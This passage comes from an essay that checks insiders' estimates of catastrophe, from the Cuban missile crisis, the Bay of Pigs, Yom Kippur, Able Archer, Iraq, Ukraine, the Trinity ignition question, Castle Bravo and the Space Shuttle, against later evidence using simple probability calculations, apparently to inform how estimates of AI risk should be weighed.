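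Other historians can't check all of this evidence. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who wrote an influential history of the crisis in 1997, had access to Kremlin files that few other scholars have seen. Blanton complained that they said little about the conditions of that access. Dobbs estimated in 2008 that less than half of the American records were public, and the Air Force released nothing about Maultsby's flight despite three years of requests. Accidents that only the armed forces recorded are therefore especially likely to be missing from the published histories.

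Bundy thought nuclear war was unlikely because Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid it, and the newer documents strongly support him on what the two leaders wanted. Dobbs agrees about that but still thinks the danger was serious because neither leader fully controlled his own forces. A frightened submarine captain or a lost pilot could have started the fighting while both leaders were trying to avoid it.

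### What one peaceful outcome can prove

Since there was no war, it is tempting to conclude that Bundy was right and Kennedy was wrong. Suppose, for the sake of a simple comparison, that both men were giving odds of the same kind of war. As in the comparison of Hubinger with a sceptic, what counts is the chance each estimate gave to peace. The likelihood ratios in favour of one in 100 are:

against one in three: 0.99 / 0.67 ≈ 1.5

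against even odds: 0.99 / 0.50 ≈ 2

A forecaster who had thought one in three and one in 100 equally plausible as the chance of war should move only to about 60% in favour of one in 100 after the crisis ended without war. Each crisis that ends this way multiplies the odds in favour of the lower estimate by about 1.5, so it would take eight in a row to favour it by 20 to one. If the rival estimate were even odds instead of one in three, five would be enough.

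The crises would also have to be equally dangerous and independent of one another. Hellman lists eleven other tense episodes of the Cold War, from the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 to a NATO exercise in 1983, but thinks none carried a risk comparable to that of 1962. So there has been in effect only one test. Going through eight such crises to get an answer would be reckless, because if the chance of war was one in three each time, the probability of avoiding war in all eight would be about 4%.

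A longer period without nuclear war is strong evidence only against extreme estimates. Hellman points out that with a 10% yearly risk of a major nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for sixty years would have been less than one in 500, which makes 10% hard to believe. But those sixty years favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only about 1.7, hardly more than the single crisis favours Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's. Hellman settles on roughly 1% a year, mainly because he would expect ten or more crises like 1962 in a thousand years and doubts that the world could survive them all.

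His doubt comes from the details of the crisis. In another paper, Hellman uses a coin toss to explain why the way a near miss unfolded can tell us more than the fact that no catastrophe followed. To apply this to the submarine story with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that a captain orders his men to arm a nuclear torpedo in a very dangerous kind of crisis, and a 2% chance in a fairly safe kind. If we knew the order had been given, that would favour the dangerous kind by 15 to one.

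We don't know that, so the calculation has to allow for a mistaken memory. Suppose there is a 10% chance of hearing such a story even if no captain gave the order, and that we would certainly hear about a real one. The chance of hearing the story is then:

in a dangerous crisis: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%

in a fairly safe crisis: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8%

The ratio falls from 15 to about 3.1, but this evidence for a higher estimate is still twice as strong as the peaceful outcome's evidence for a lower one. The same method works for reassuring facts. Khrushchev was much more likely to turn his ships around early if he was determined to avoid a war, so that decision favours a lower estimate.

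### What each estimate left out

Kennedy and Bundy sat in the same meetings and read many of the same secret reports, yet Kennedy's recorded odds of war were more than thirty times Bundy's odds of nuclear war. Access to secrets can't explain much of that difference. More of it probably comes from what each man was estimating and which dangers he had in mind, which later evidence lets us compare.

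Bernstein found that nobody in ExComm dwelt on the chance of a catastrophic mistake, such as an officer misunderstanding an order or launching a weapon without one. Dillon's statement that "we didn't think there was any real risk" may accurately report what he and his allies thought, but it is poor evidence about a danger they had barely considered.

Bundy's one in 100 is reasonable as the chance that Kennedy or Khrushchev would deliberately start a nuclear war. It looks too low once accidents are included. Suppose the chance of a deliberate war was 1%, and that four separate incidents, such as the one with the submarine, each had a 2% chance of setting off a nuclear war. The total would be:

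1 − 0.99 × 0.98^4 ≈ 8.7%

The 2% figures are guesses, but even risks that small add up. Four small dangers that Bundy left out would have raised his estimate almost ninefold, close to Nitze's one in ten. Ellsberg thought the true risk on 27 October was higher than Nitze's figure, for reasons he said no American had known for thirty or forty years. Hellman, who has studied the same evidence, puts the chance of a crisis like the one in 1962 leading to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%.

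Bundy's estimate also assumed that Kennedy and Khrushchev were in charge. In 1968, Robert Kennedy said of the fourteen people most involved in the American debate that if six of them had been president, "the world might have been blown up". Bundy could leave out that risk because he was looking back, but a forecaster in 1960 would have had to include it, not knowing who would be president.

Later evidence shows that Khrushchev was more anxious to avoid a war than many people in Washington realised, which makes Kennedy's estimate of one in three look high for a deliberate Soviet decision to fight. But if the Americans had invaded, the war would have been far more likely to turn nuclear than Kennedy could have known. He may also have made more allowance for accidents than Bundy did. Dobbs writes that Kennedy, who had commanded a patrol boat in the Second World War, came away believing that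 "the military always screws up everything".

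## Five other crises in which insiders gave odds

Kennedy had learned to distrust military forecasts eighteen months before the missile crisis. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told his administration that an invasion of Cuba by exiles had "a fair chance of ultimate success". He let it go ahead, and Castro's forces crushed it within three days. Insiders also judged the danger before or after four other crises: the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, a NATO exercise in 1983, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the fighting in Ukraine in 2022. For most of these crises, later evidence shows which way the insiders erred.

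### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

The CIA planned to land about a thousand Cuban exiles near the city of Trinidad and hoped that other Cubans would join them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan without having seen much of the force. They relied on a briefing on 31 January and on what they called "second and third hand reports" of how well the exiles could fight. They gave the plan a "fair chance" in the last of their seventeen conclusions. They also warned that the supply arrangements were "marginal at best", and that Castro's army could eventually overrun the beachhead without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements.

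Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, later said he had meant "fair" as a warning, like a C on a school test. *War and Chance* (Friedman 2019) reports that others interpreted the word in different ways. McNamara understood that the plan would probably fail. David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it.

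Fifteen years after the invasion, Gray told a historian that the Chiefs had put the chance of success at about three in ten. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, which takes the story from a book Tetlock co-wrote, gives 25%. Both numbers come from after the defeat, when Gray had good reason to remember being pessimistic.

Other officers gave odds before the landing. In late February three of them spent four days at the exiles' training camp in Guatemala. According to Bates and Rosenbloom (1998), in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, they put the odds against surprising Castro at 85 to 15 and said the invasion would fail without surprise. If they were right, the chance of success was at most 15%. McNamara told an inquiry in May 1961 that he had understood the chance of uprisings to be four or five in ten, as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* shows. Suppose success required both surprise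 and an uprising, and the chance of an uprising was 45% whether or not the landing surprised Castro:

0.15 × 0.45 ≈ 7%

That is about a quarter of Gray's figure. But after the inspection, the Chiefs told Kennedy they expected the landing to succeed initially.

Kennedy then approved a different plan. In March he decided that Trinidad was too conspicuous, and the CIA switched to the Bay of Pigs, where swamps cut the beaches off from mountains 80 miles away. The Chiefs spent about an hour on the alternative sites, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of another session of the inquiry. They still preferred Trinidad, but apparently nobody made that clear to Kennedy. General Earle Wheeler, who directed the Chiefs' staff, told the inquiry he had given the new plan "less than a fair chance".

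The exiles landed on 17 April. Castro's bombers, propeller fighters and jets attacked that morning and sank a supply ship. Two days later the exiles ran out of ammunition. The Chiefs had warned in February that the air strikes could fail if Cuba had jets. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, admitted afterwards that his planners had thought the jets were unarmed. He also said they had underestimated how quickly Castro could move his troops and how hard they would fight. *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick* (1961) raised the possibility that the invasion was "doomed in advance".

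The insiders were too hopeful about the Bay of Pigs invasion. Their specific mistakes about Castro's forces are better evidence of this than the defeat, which doesn't prove it on its own. Much of the damage came from the wording of their forecast, because Kennedy mistook a doubtful forecast for an endorsement.

### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. A day earlier, Israel's Military Intelligence, led by Major General Eli Zeira, had called the probability of war "low". Its research department, headed by Brigadier General Arye Shalev, was the only body in the country that assessed intelligence, so ministers had no second opinion.

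Both men could see that the Egyptian and Syrian armies had gathered at the front lines in unprecedented numbers, and they had received many reports warning of war. Zeira thought Egypt was holding an exercise, as it had in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes him explaining that an officer who sees troops massing "for the fourth time" assumes it is another drill.

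He also had a theory, which Israelis came to call "the conception". Under this theory, Egypt wouldn't go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and disable Israeli airfields, and Syria wouldn't launch a full-scale attack without Egypt. This had been a sensible reading of Egyptian thinking a few years earlier. But by 1973, President Anwar Sadat had settled for a smaller war that didn't require that air power, in which his troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay within range of their own anti-aircraft missiles.

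On 5 October, Military Intelligence issued a paper that listed many signs that Egypt and Syria were ready to attack. In paragraph 40, it nevertheless concluded that the probability of Egypt resuming the fighting was low, because Egypt hadn't changed its view of the balance of forces. At one point, the department assessed the probability as "lower than low". By 5 October, five of the department's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but ministers and generals outside Military Intelligence didn't know that.

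In later testimony that the Defense Ministry has since released, the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, said that he and his colleagues took phrases such as "slim chances" to mean that a war "will not happen" (Ynetnews' *Ex-IDF chief's testimony reveals truth hidden from public*). A forecaster who said "low" and meant 10% would therefore have misled him badly.

Israel set up the Agranat Commission of inquiry within weeks of the war. Its interim report came out in April 1974, but Elazar's full testimony stayed secret for decades. The Agranat Commission (1974) found that Zeira did not tell the army to expect war until 4.30 on the morning of the attack, and that he predicted it would start four hours later than it did. The commission blamed the analysts' "obdurate adherence" to the conception. It also faulted Zeira for promising that he could always give enough warning for the army to call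 up its reserves. The army relied on that promise and had no detailed plan for holding off both enemies with its regular troops alone.

Zeira's promise rested partly on secret listening devices inside Egypt. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) sets out the historian Uri Bar-Joseph's argument that Israel's leaders trusted these devices too much and believed they were switched on when they were not. Silence from working devices would have been good evidence that Egypt wasn't preparing to attack, but devices that were off would have been silent whether or not Egypt was preparing to attack. Elazar and the ministers had access to Israel's best intelligence but didn't know how much some of it could tell them.

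The forecast understated the risk, and the outcome counts heavily against it. If "low" meant 5% and the five worried analysts would have said 80%, the attack favours the analysts' estimate over the forecast by 16 to one.

Historians have questioned other parts of the story. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* points out that Yigael Yadin, a member of the commission, had argued ten years earlier that prime ministers should hear from several intelligence chiefs. That belief may have influenced his judgment of what went wrong in 1973. Elazar's memory is also open to doubt. He testified that he had been more worried than Zeira during an alarm in the spring of 1973, but *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception*, which checks the participants' memories against minutes of their meetings, concludes that neither the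 government nor the army's commanders thought war was imminent that spring.

### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983 NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with Moscow were very bad. Two months earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Western Europe. American insiders later disagreed about whether Soviet leaders had believed the exercise was cover for a real attack.

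In May 1984 the intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not "perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Leonard Perroots was never satisfied with that assessment. He had run intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, had seen Warsaw Pact forces go on alert, and had advised against raising American readiness in response. When he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency in January 1989, he sent a letter arguing that war had been very close.

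His letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to reexamine the matter. Its staff read American intelligence files and interviewed British and American officials, but could not consult Soviet archives. In February 1990 the board rejected the agencies' calm view. It wrote that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It gave no odds and admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

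The government declassified the board's review in 2015. By then historians could read the files of several of Moscow's former allies. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) uses those files to argue that the Warsaw Pact watched the exercise calmly. Project RYaN, the Soviet-led effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, was supposed to have raised the alarm, but Miles found that it was "nowhere near operational" in 1983. Soviet officials who would have been involved in any response don't mention Able Archer in their memoirs. The head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm thought the most dangerous moment of those years was the shooting down of the airliner.

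Miles also traced most of the evidence for a near miss to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. Gordievsky was either an author or the apparent source of four books that described Soviet panic over the exercise, and later writers cited the books as if they supported one another. He seems to have been less alarmed than some of his readers. A 2018 biography quotes him as saying the exercise was "not a cause of urgent concern".

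The 1990 review therefore probably exaggerated how frightened Soviet leaders were, and the 1984 estimate looks closer to the truth. That verdict could still change, because the KGB's own archives remain largely closed and Moscow didn't tell its allies everything. In 2021, a year after Miles's article, the State Department published Perroots's letter, which reported that some Soviet air units had received orders to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Commanders can give such an order as a precaution without expecting an attack. But even with calm leaders in Moscow, a frightened pilot or a faulty radar could have made aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs dangerous.

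### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly assessed whether Iraq had banned weapons. United Nations inspectors had been out of the country since 1998, so the analysts relied on satellite photographs, intercepted messages, defectors and Iraq's long record of hiding things. They admitted in the National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the Iraqi programmes.

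They nevertheless had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, though nobody attached a percentage to that phrase. They had only moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon. They also judged that it had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a device by the end of the decade, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme.

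The analysts worked fast because senators had asked for the estimate only in September. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate committee's inquiry, the agencies had never before produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's banned weapons and had last assessed them thoroughly in December 2000.

Most members of Congress relied on a public version, which the CIA released a week before they voted on whether to authorise war. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" between this version and the secret one. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words that the public didn't see in 2002. Where the analysts had written "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, the public version stated as fact that Iraq had continued them. It also left out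 the admission about missing information. The CIA left out its insiders' doubts when it addressed outsiders, whereas Coxon claims that AI executives leave out their fears.

After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned captured officials. Its main report, published in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found some old chemical shells, but no biological weapons and no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart some programmes once sanctions ended, and he had let Iran believe that he might still have banned weapons.

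The insiders overestimated the threat from Iraq. They were wrong about chemical and biological weapons and about the nuclear programme, but right that some missiles broke the range limit and that Iraq had no nuclear weapon. If "high confidence" meant 90%, perfectly calibrated analysts would still be wrong one time in ten. But much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from a single Iraqi defector in Germany, whom the CIA called Curveball and who later admitted lying. Readers would have found both the laboratory claim and the story of Able Archer much less convincing if they had known how much each depended on one informant.

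### Ukraine, 2022

The journalist Bob Woodward reported in *War* (October 2024) that in the autumn of 2022 the White House believed there was a 50% chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Tactical weapons are relatively small and meant for the battlefield. The estimate had previously been 5%, then 10%. Woodward attributes the jump to secret reports that Vladimir Putin was desperate about his army's losses.

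Some of the reasons for alarm were public. Ukrainian troops had broken through Russian lines near Kharkiv in early September. On 21 September Putin called up reservists, threatened to use "all the means at our disposal" to defend Russian territory and added that he wasn't bluffing. Nine days later he announced that Russia was annexing four Ukrainian regions it only partly controlled. On 6 October President Joe Biden told donors that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis.

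Other journalists have reported that the 50% was conditional. David Sanger wrote in *The New York Times* in March 2024 that the CIA gave that figure for one scenario, in which Ukrainian forces destroyed the Russian defences and seemed about to retake Crimea. In 2025 Adam Entous reported in the same newspaper that American intelligence had overheard General Sergei Surovikin, Russia's commander in Ukraine, talking about using tactical nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian troops from crossing the Dnipro river. He wrote that the agencies put the chance of nuclear use at 50% if the Russian lines in the south collapsed.

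The condition matters as much here as it did for Christiano's coin flip. Suppose the lines had a 20% chance of collapsing, and the risk of nuclear use was 50% if they did and 5% if they didn't. The overall risk would then be:

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14%

The Russian lines didn't collapse. In November Russia withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson and back across the Dnipro in fairly good order. American officials had said throughout that they saw no sign of Russia preparing to use nuclear weapons, though they might not have noticed if Russia had moved a few small ones. Putin said in late October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense.

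Nobody can yet say whether the estimate was too high. The scenario it referred to never happened. American officials warned Russia privately, and China and India spoke out publicly against nuclear threats, so the alarm may have reduced the risk. William Burns, then CIA director, said in September 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk". He and the other officials who described the episode were also describing their own success in handling it, as Sorensen was when he reported Kennedy's odds. The archives in Washington and Moscow that would show what Putin considered remain closed.

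### Which way the errors ran, and why

The table separates what people wrote or said at the time from what they recalled, reported or reconstructed afterwards.

| Crisis | At the time | Afterwards | Later evidence | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | "Fair chance"; 15% chance of surprise | About 30% (Gray, 15 years later) | Castro's forces won in three days | Too hopeful |
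| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | "Low", even "lower than low" | "Slim" meant "will not happen" (Elazar, 1974) | Egypt and Syria attacked | Too calm |
| Able Archer, 1983 | No public odds | No imminent danger perceived (1984); possible "hair trigger" (1990) | East-bloc files show calm; KGB files closed | 1990 review probably too alarmed |
| Iraq, 2002 | "High confidence" | None | Searchers found no active programmes or stockpiles | Too alarmed |
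| Ukraine, 2022 | "Prospect of Armageddon" (Biden) | 50% (Woodward, 2024), apparently conditional | Russia used no nuclear weapon; archives closed | Unknown |

This table doesn't show that insiders are usually wrong, since people remember these cases because something went badly or somebody thought it nearly had. If analysts call an attack unlikely on 1,000 occasions, mean 2% each time and are perfectly calibrated, about 20 attacks will follow. Historians will write books about those 20 and hardly anyone will study the other 980 occasions, so a reader of the books would think the analysts were hopeless. Measuring an error rate requires collecting the forecasts before knowing how they turned out. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) recommends judging many forecasts together for this reason, and Friedman's own tests of that kind found national security officials overconfident.

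Famous cases are more useful for finding out how insiders go wrong. In both 1973 and 2002, analysts had a theory they could use to explain away almost anything they saw. Zeira's staff expected Egypt to hold exercises, so they took troops massing at the canal for an exercise. American analysts in 2002 expected Iraq to hide its weapons, so they took gaps in the evidence as a sign that it had hidden them well. They wrote that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of its "vigorous denial and deception". The Israelis ended up underestimating the threat, while the Americans overestimated it. A forecaster who knows that an insider has a fixed theory therefore has a reason to trust the insider's number less, but can't tell from that alone which way to adjust it.

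Pressure from superiors is easier to correct for, because it tends to push forecasts towards what the superiors already believe or want. Shortly before the 1973 war, an Israeli intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack (Keinon, *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*). In 1961 the Joint Chiefs toned down the doubts of Gray's committee without being reprimanded, according to Bates and Rosenbloom, because the invasion was the CIA's project and they thought it would be impertinent to criticise it. The presidential commission on Iraq found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, but it did find that analysts worked in an atmosphere that discouraged doubts about what everyone assumed.

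Fear of missing a threat pushes the other way. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American analysts had thought, and in September 2001 the agencies failed to prevent the attacks on New York and Washington. Nobody working on Iraq in 2002 wanted to be responsible for a third such failure. Suppose an official expects to suffer ten times as much for missing an attack as for raising a false alarm. If p is the probability of an attack, warning is the safer choice for the official whenever

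10 × p > 1 − p, so p > 1/11 ≈ 9%

A warning from this official means only that the chance of an attack is above about 9%, but the public will probably take it to mean that an attack is likely.

Israel's generals went through a similar swing. The Agranat Commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Shalev from their posts for missing the attack of 1973. When Sadat offered to visit Jerusalem in November 1977, the new chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that the visit might be cover for another war. Sadat came, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty sixteen months later. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, argues that Israel studied the surprise of 1973 for decades but still fell back into groupthink and contempt for its enemy before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023.

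## Builders who estimated the danger of their own machines

The officials in those crises were mostly guessing what other governments would do. AI developers are judging something they make themselves, as were the physicists who built the first atomic bomb, the managers and engineers behind the Space Shuttle, and the industry that promoted nuclear power. These builders also put odds on disaster or tried to rule it out, and most of their estimates can be checked against later events.

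### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, three years before the first atomic test, Edward Teller asked a group of physicists at Berkeley what a nuclear explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough for that, each burning region might ignite the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

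Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The first bomb had already gone off by then, although Bethe said the physicists had settled the question beforehand. The report compared the rate at which burning nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which hot electrons would radiate it away. Because air is so transparent, most of that radiation would escape without heating anything. The fire could spread only if the nitrogen released energy faster than the electrons radiated it away.

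Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a dangerous value. For example, they assumed that every nitrogen reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, according to the report's abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such high temperatures. In a large fireball, light would also carry extra energy away from the electrons through an effect that Compton had discovered.

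Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still mentioned a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called further work highly desirable, but they gave no probability. Their method shows whether a fire would spread under given assumptions, so a probability would also require a judgement about how likely those assumptions were to be wrong.

The famous figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton had decided to proceed only if calculations put the chance of disaster below three in a million. So the figure was a limit he had set in advance, which the result supposedly met. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is a ninth as large. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood"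 Compton, who had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's. No calculation that produced the number is known.

Bethe's wording became firmer over the years. Soon after the war, Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In the 1970s he wrote that there was "no chance whatever" of it. In 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

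Los Alamos did seriously underestimate a later weapon, Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb it tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, and that reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

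The same laboratory had the relevant theory in both cases, but Konopinski's group looked for the worst case and left a margin for error, while the designers of Castle Bravo tried to predict the actual yield. A conclusion based on pessimistic assumptions can hold despite several mistakes about how reactive nitrogen is. Neither approach gives much protection against a reaction nobody has thought of.

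### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to explain why forecasters shouldn't take a tiny official probability at face value. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has shown only that this is the chance if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is

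P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million. Adding the expert's original estimate of one in a billion barely changes that, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the expert reported.

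A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, which put the chance of one kind of planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the reasoning. Repairing it lowered the estimated risk, but until then the operators had been relying on a flawed argument.

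The formula can also be applied to the first atomic test. Suppose the physicists' argument ruled out ignition completely if it was sound, but had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and that a flaw would leave one chance in a thousand of ignition:

0 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

That is more than three times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. Both inputs are guesses, but somebody in 1945 would have needed good reasons to choose much smaller ones.

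The same correction changes a high estimate by a much smaller factor. Suppose an outside forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the reasoning behind Hubinger's 10% is unsound, and would put the risk at 1% if it is. The forecaster's estimate is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.5%. Serious doubt about the argument cuts Hubinger's number roughly in half, whereas slight doubt multiplied the one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand.

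### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

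The engineers had evidence for their view. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and 121 had failed. Feynman thought that careful inspection might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two of these rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the rockets in the count had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

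People disagreed in the same way about the main engines. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, their managers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent engineer advising NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 500 runs of 500 seconds each. That gave each engine about a 1 in 500 chance of an unpleasant surprise on each mission, not counting the problems that engineers already knew about.

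Managers also treated near misses as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on flights before the one where a seal failed and destroyed *Challenger*. In one case the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the seal to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The designers hadn't expected any crack, so the bridge doesn't necessarily have strength to spare just because it's still standing.

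NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares several earlier predictions of the Shuttle's risk with a reconstruction that NASA's Teri Hamlin made with hindsight. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* adds two estimates, one from before the *Challenger* accident and one from just after it.

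| Source of estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA's estimate before *Challenger*, as a later director recalled it | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wiggins analysis, before *Challenger* | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Working engineers, as Feynman reported | About 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax analysis, before *Challenger* | 1 in 35 |
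| Contractor's study just after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 |
| Actual losses over the whole programme | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |
| Hamlin's reconstruction of the early flights | 1 in 12 to 1 in 10 |

Unlike the missile crisis, the Shuttle offered enough trials to settle an argument. With a risk of 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights is

(135 × 134 / 2) × 0.01² × 0.99^133 ≈ 24%

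NASA managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights. The chance of exactly two losses is about 24% under the engineers' estimate and less than one in a million under the managers', so the record is about 260,000 times more likely if the engineers were right.

The engineers' estimates were close to the average risk for the whole programme, but they seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell substantially only after the accidents exposed them. Of the early estimates, the Weatherwax figure was closest to the reconstructed risk, but it was still about three times too low.

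The reconstruction is a model too, and Hamlin made it knowing about both accidents. An early press account of the study, quoted by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those odds, NASA would have had only about a 7% chance, (8/9)^9 × (9/10)^15, of safely completing the 24 flights that preceded *Challenger*'s last launch. NASA may well have been lucky, but the true risk could also have been somewhat lower than the reconstruction suggests.

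Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the real risk just before the *Challenger* accident was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. If the real risk was 1 in 10, careful analysts would have arrived at about 1 in 50. Nearly all of the managers' error therefore came from disregarding available evidence, which accounted for a factor of about 2,000. The remaining factor of five came from dangers that people didn't know about or had underrated.

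During the Apollo programme, one of NASA's own analyses put the chance of success below 5%. The administrator feared that such estimates "could do irreparable harm", and NASA stopped producing them. Apollo then landed astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts, so builders' estimates can also be much too pessimistic.

### Nuclear reactors

The American nuclear industry had very little operating experience when it first tried to calculate the chance of a meltdown. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. It hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to direct a study that took 60 people three years. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial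 reactors of the kind studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years in total, without a meltdown.

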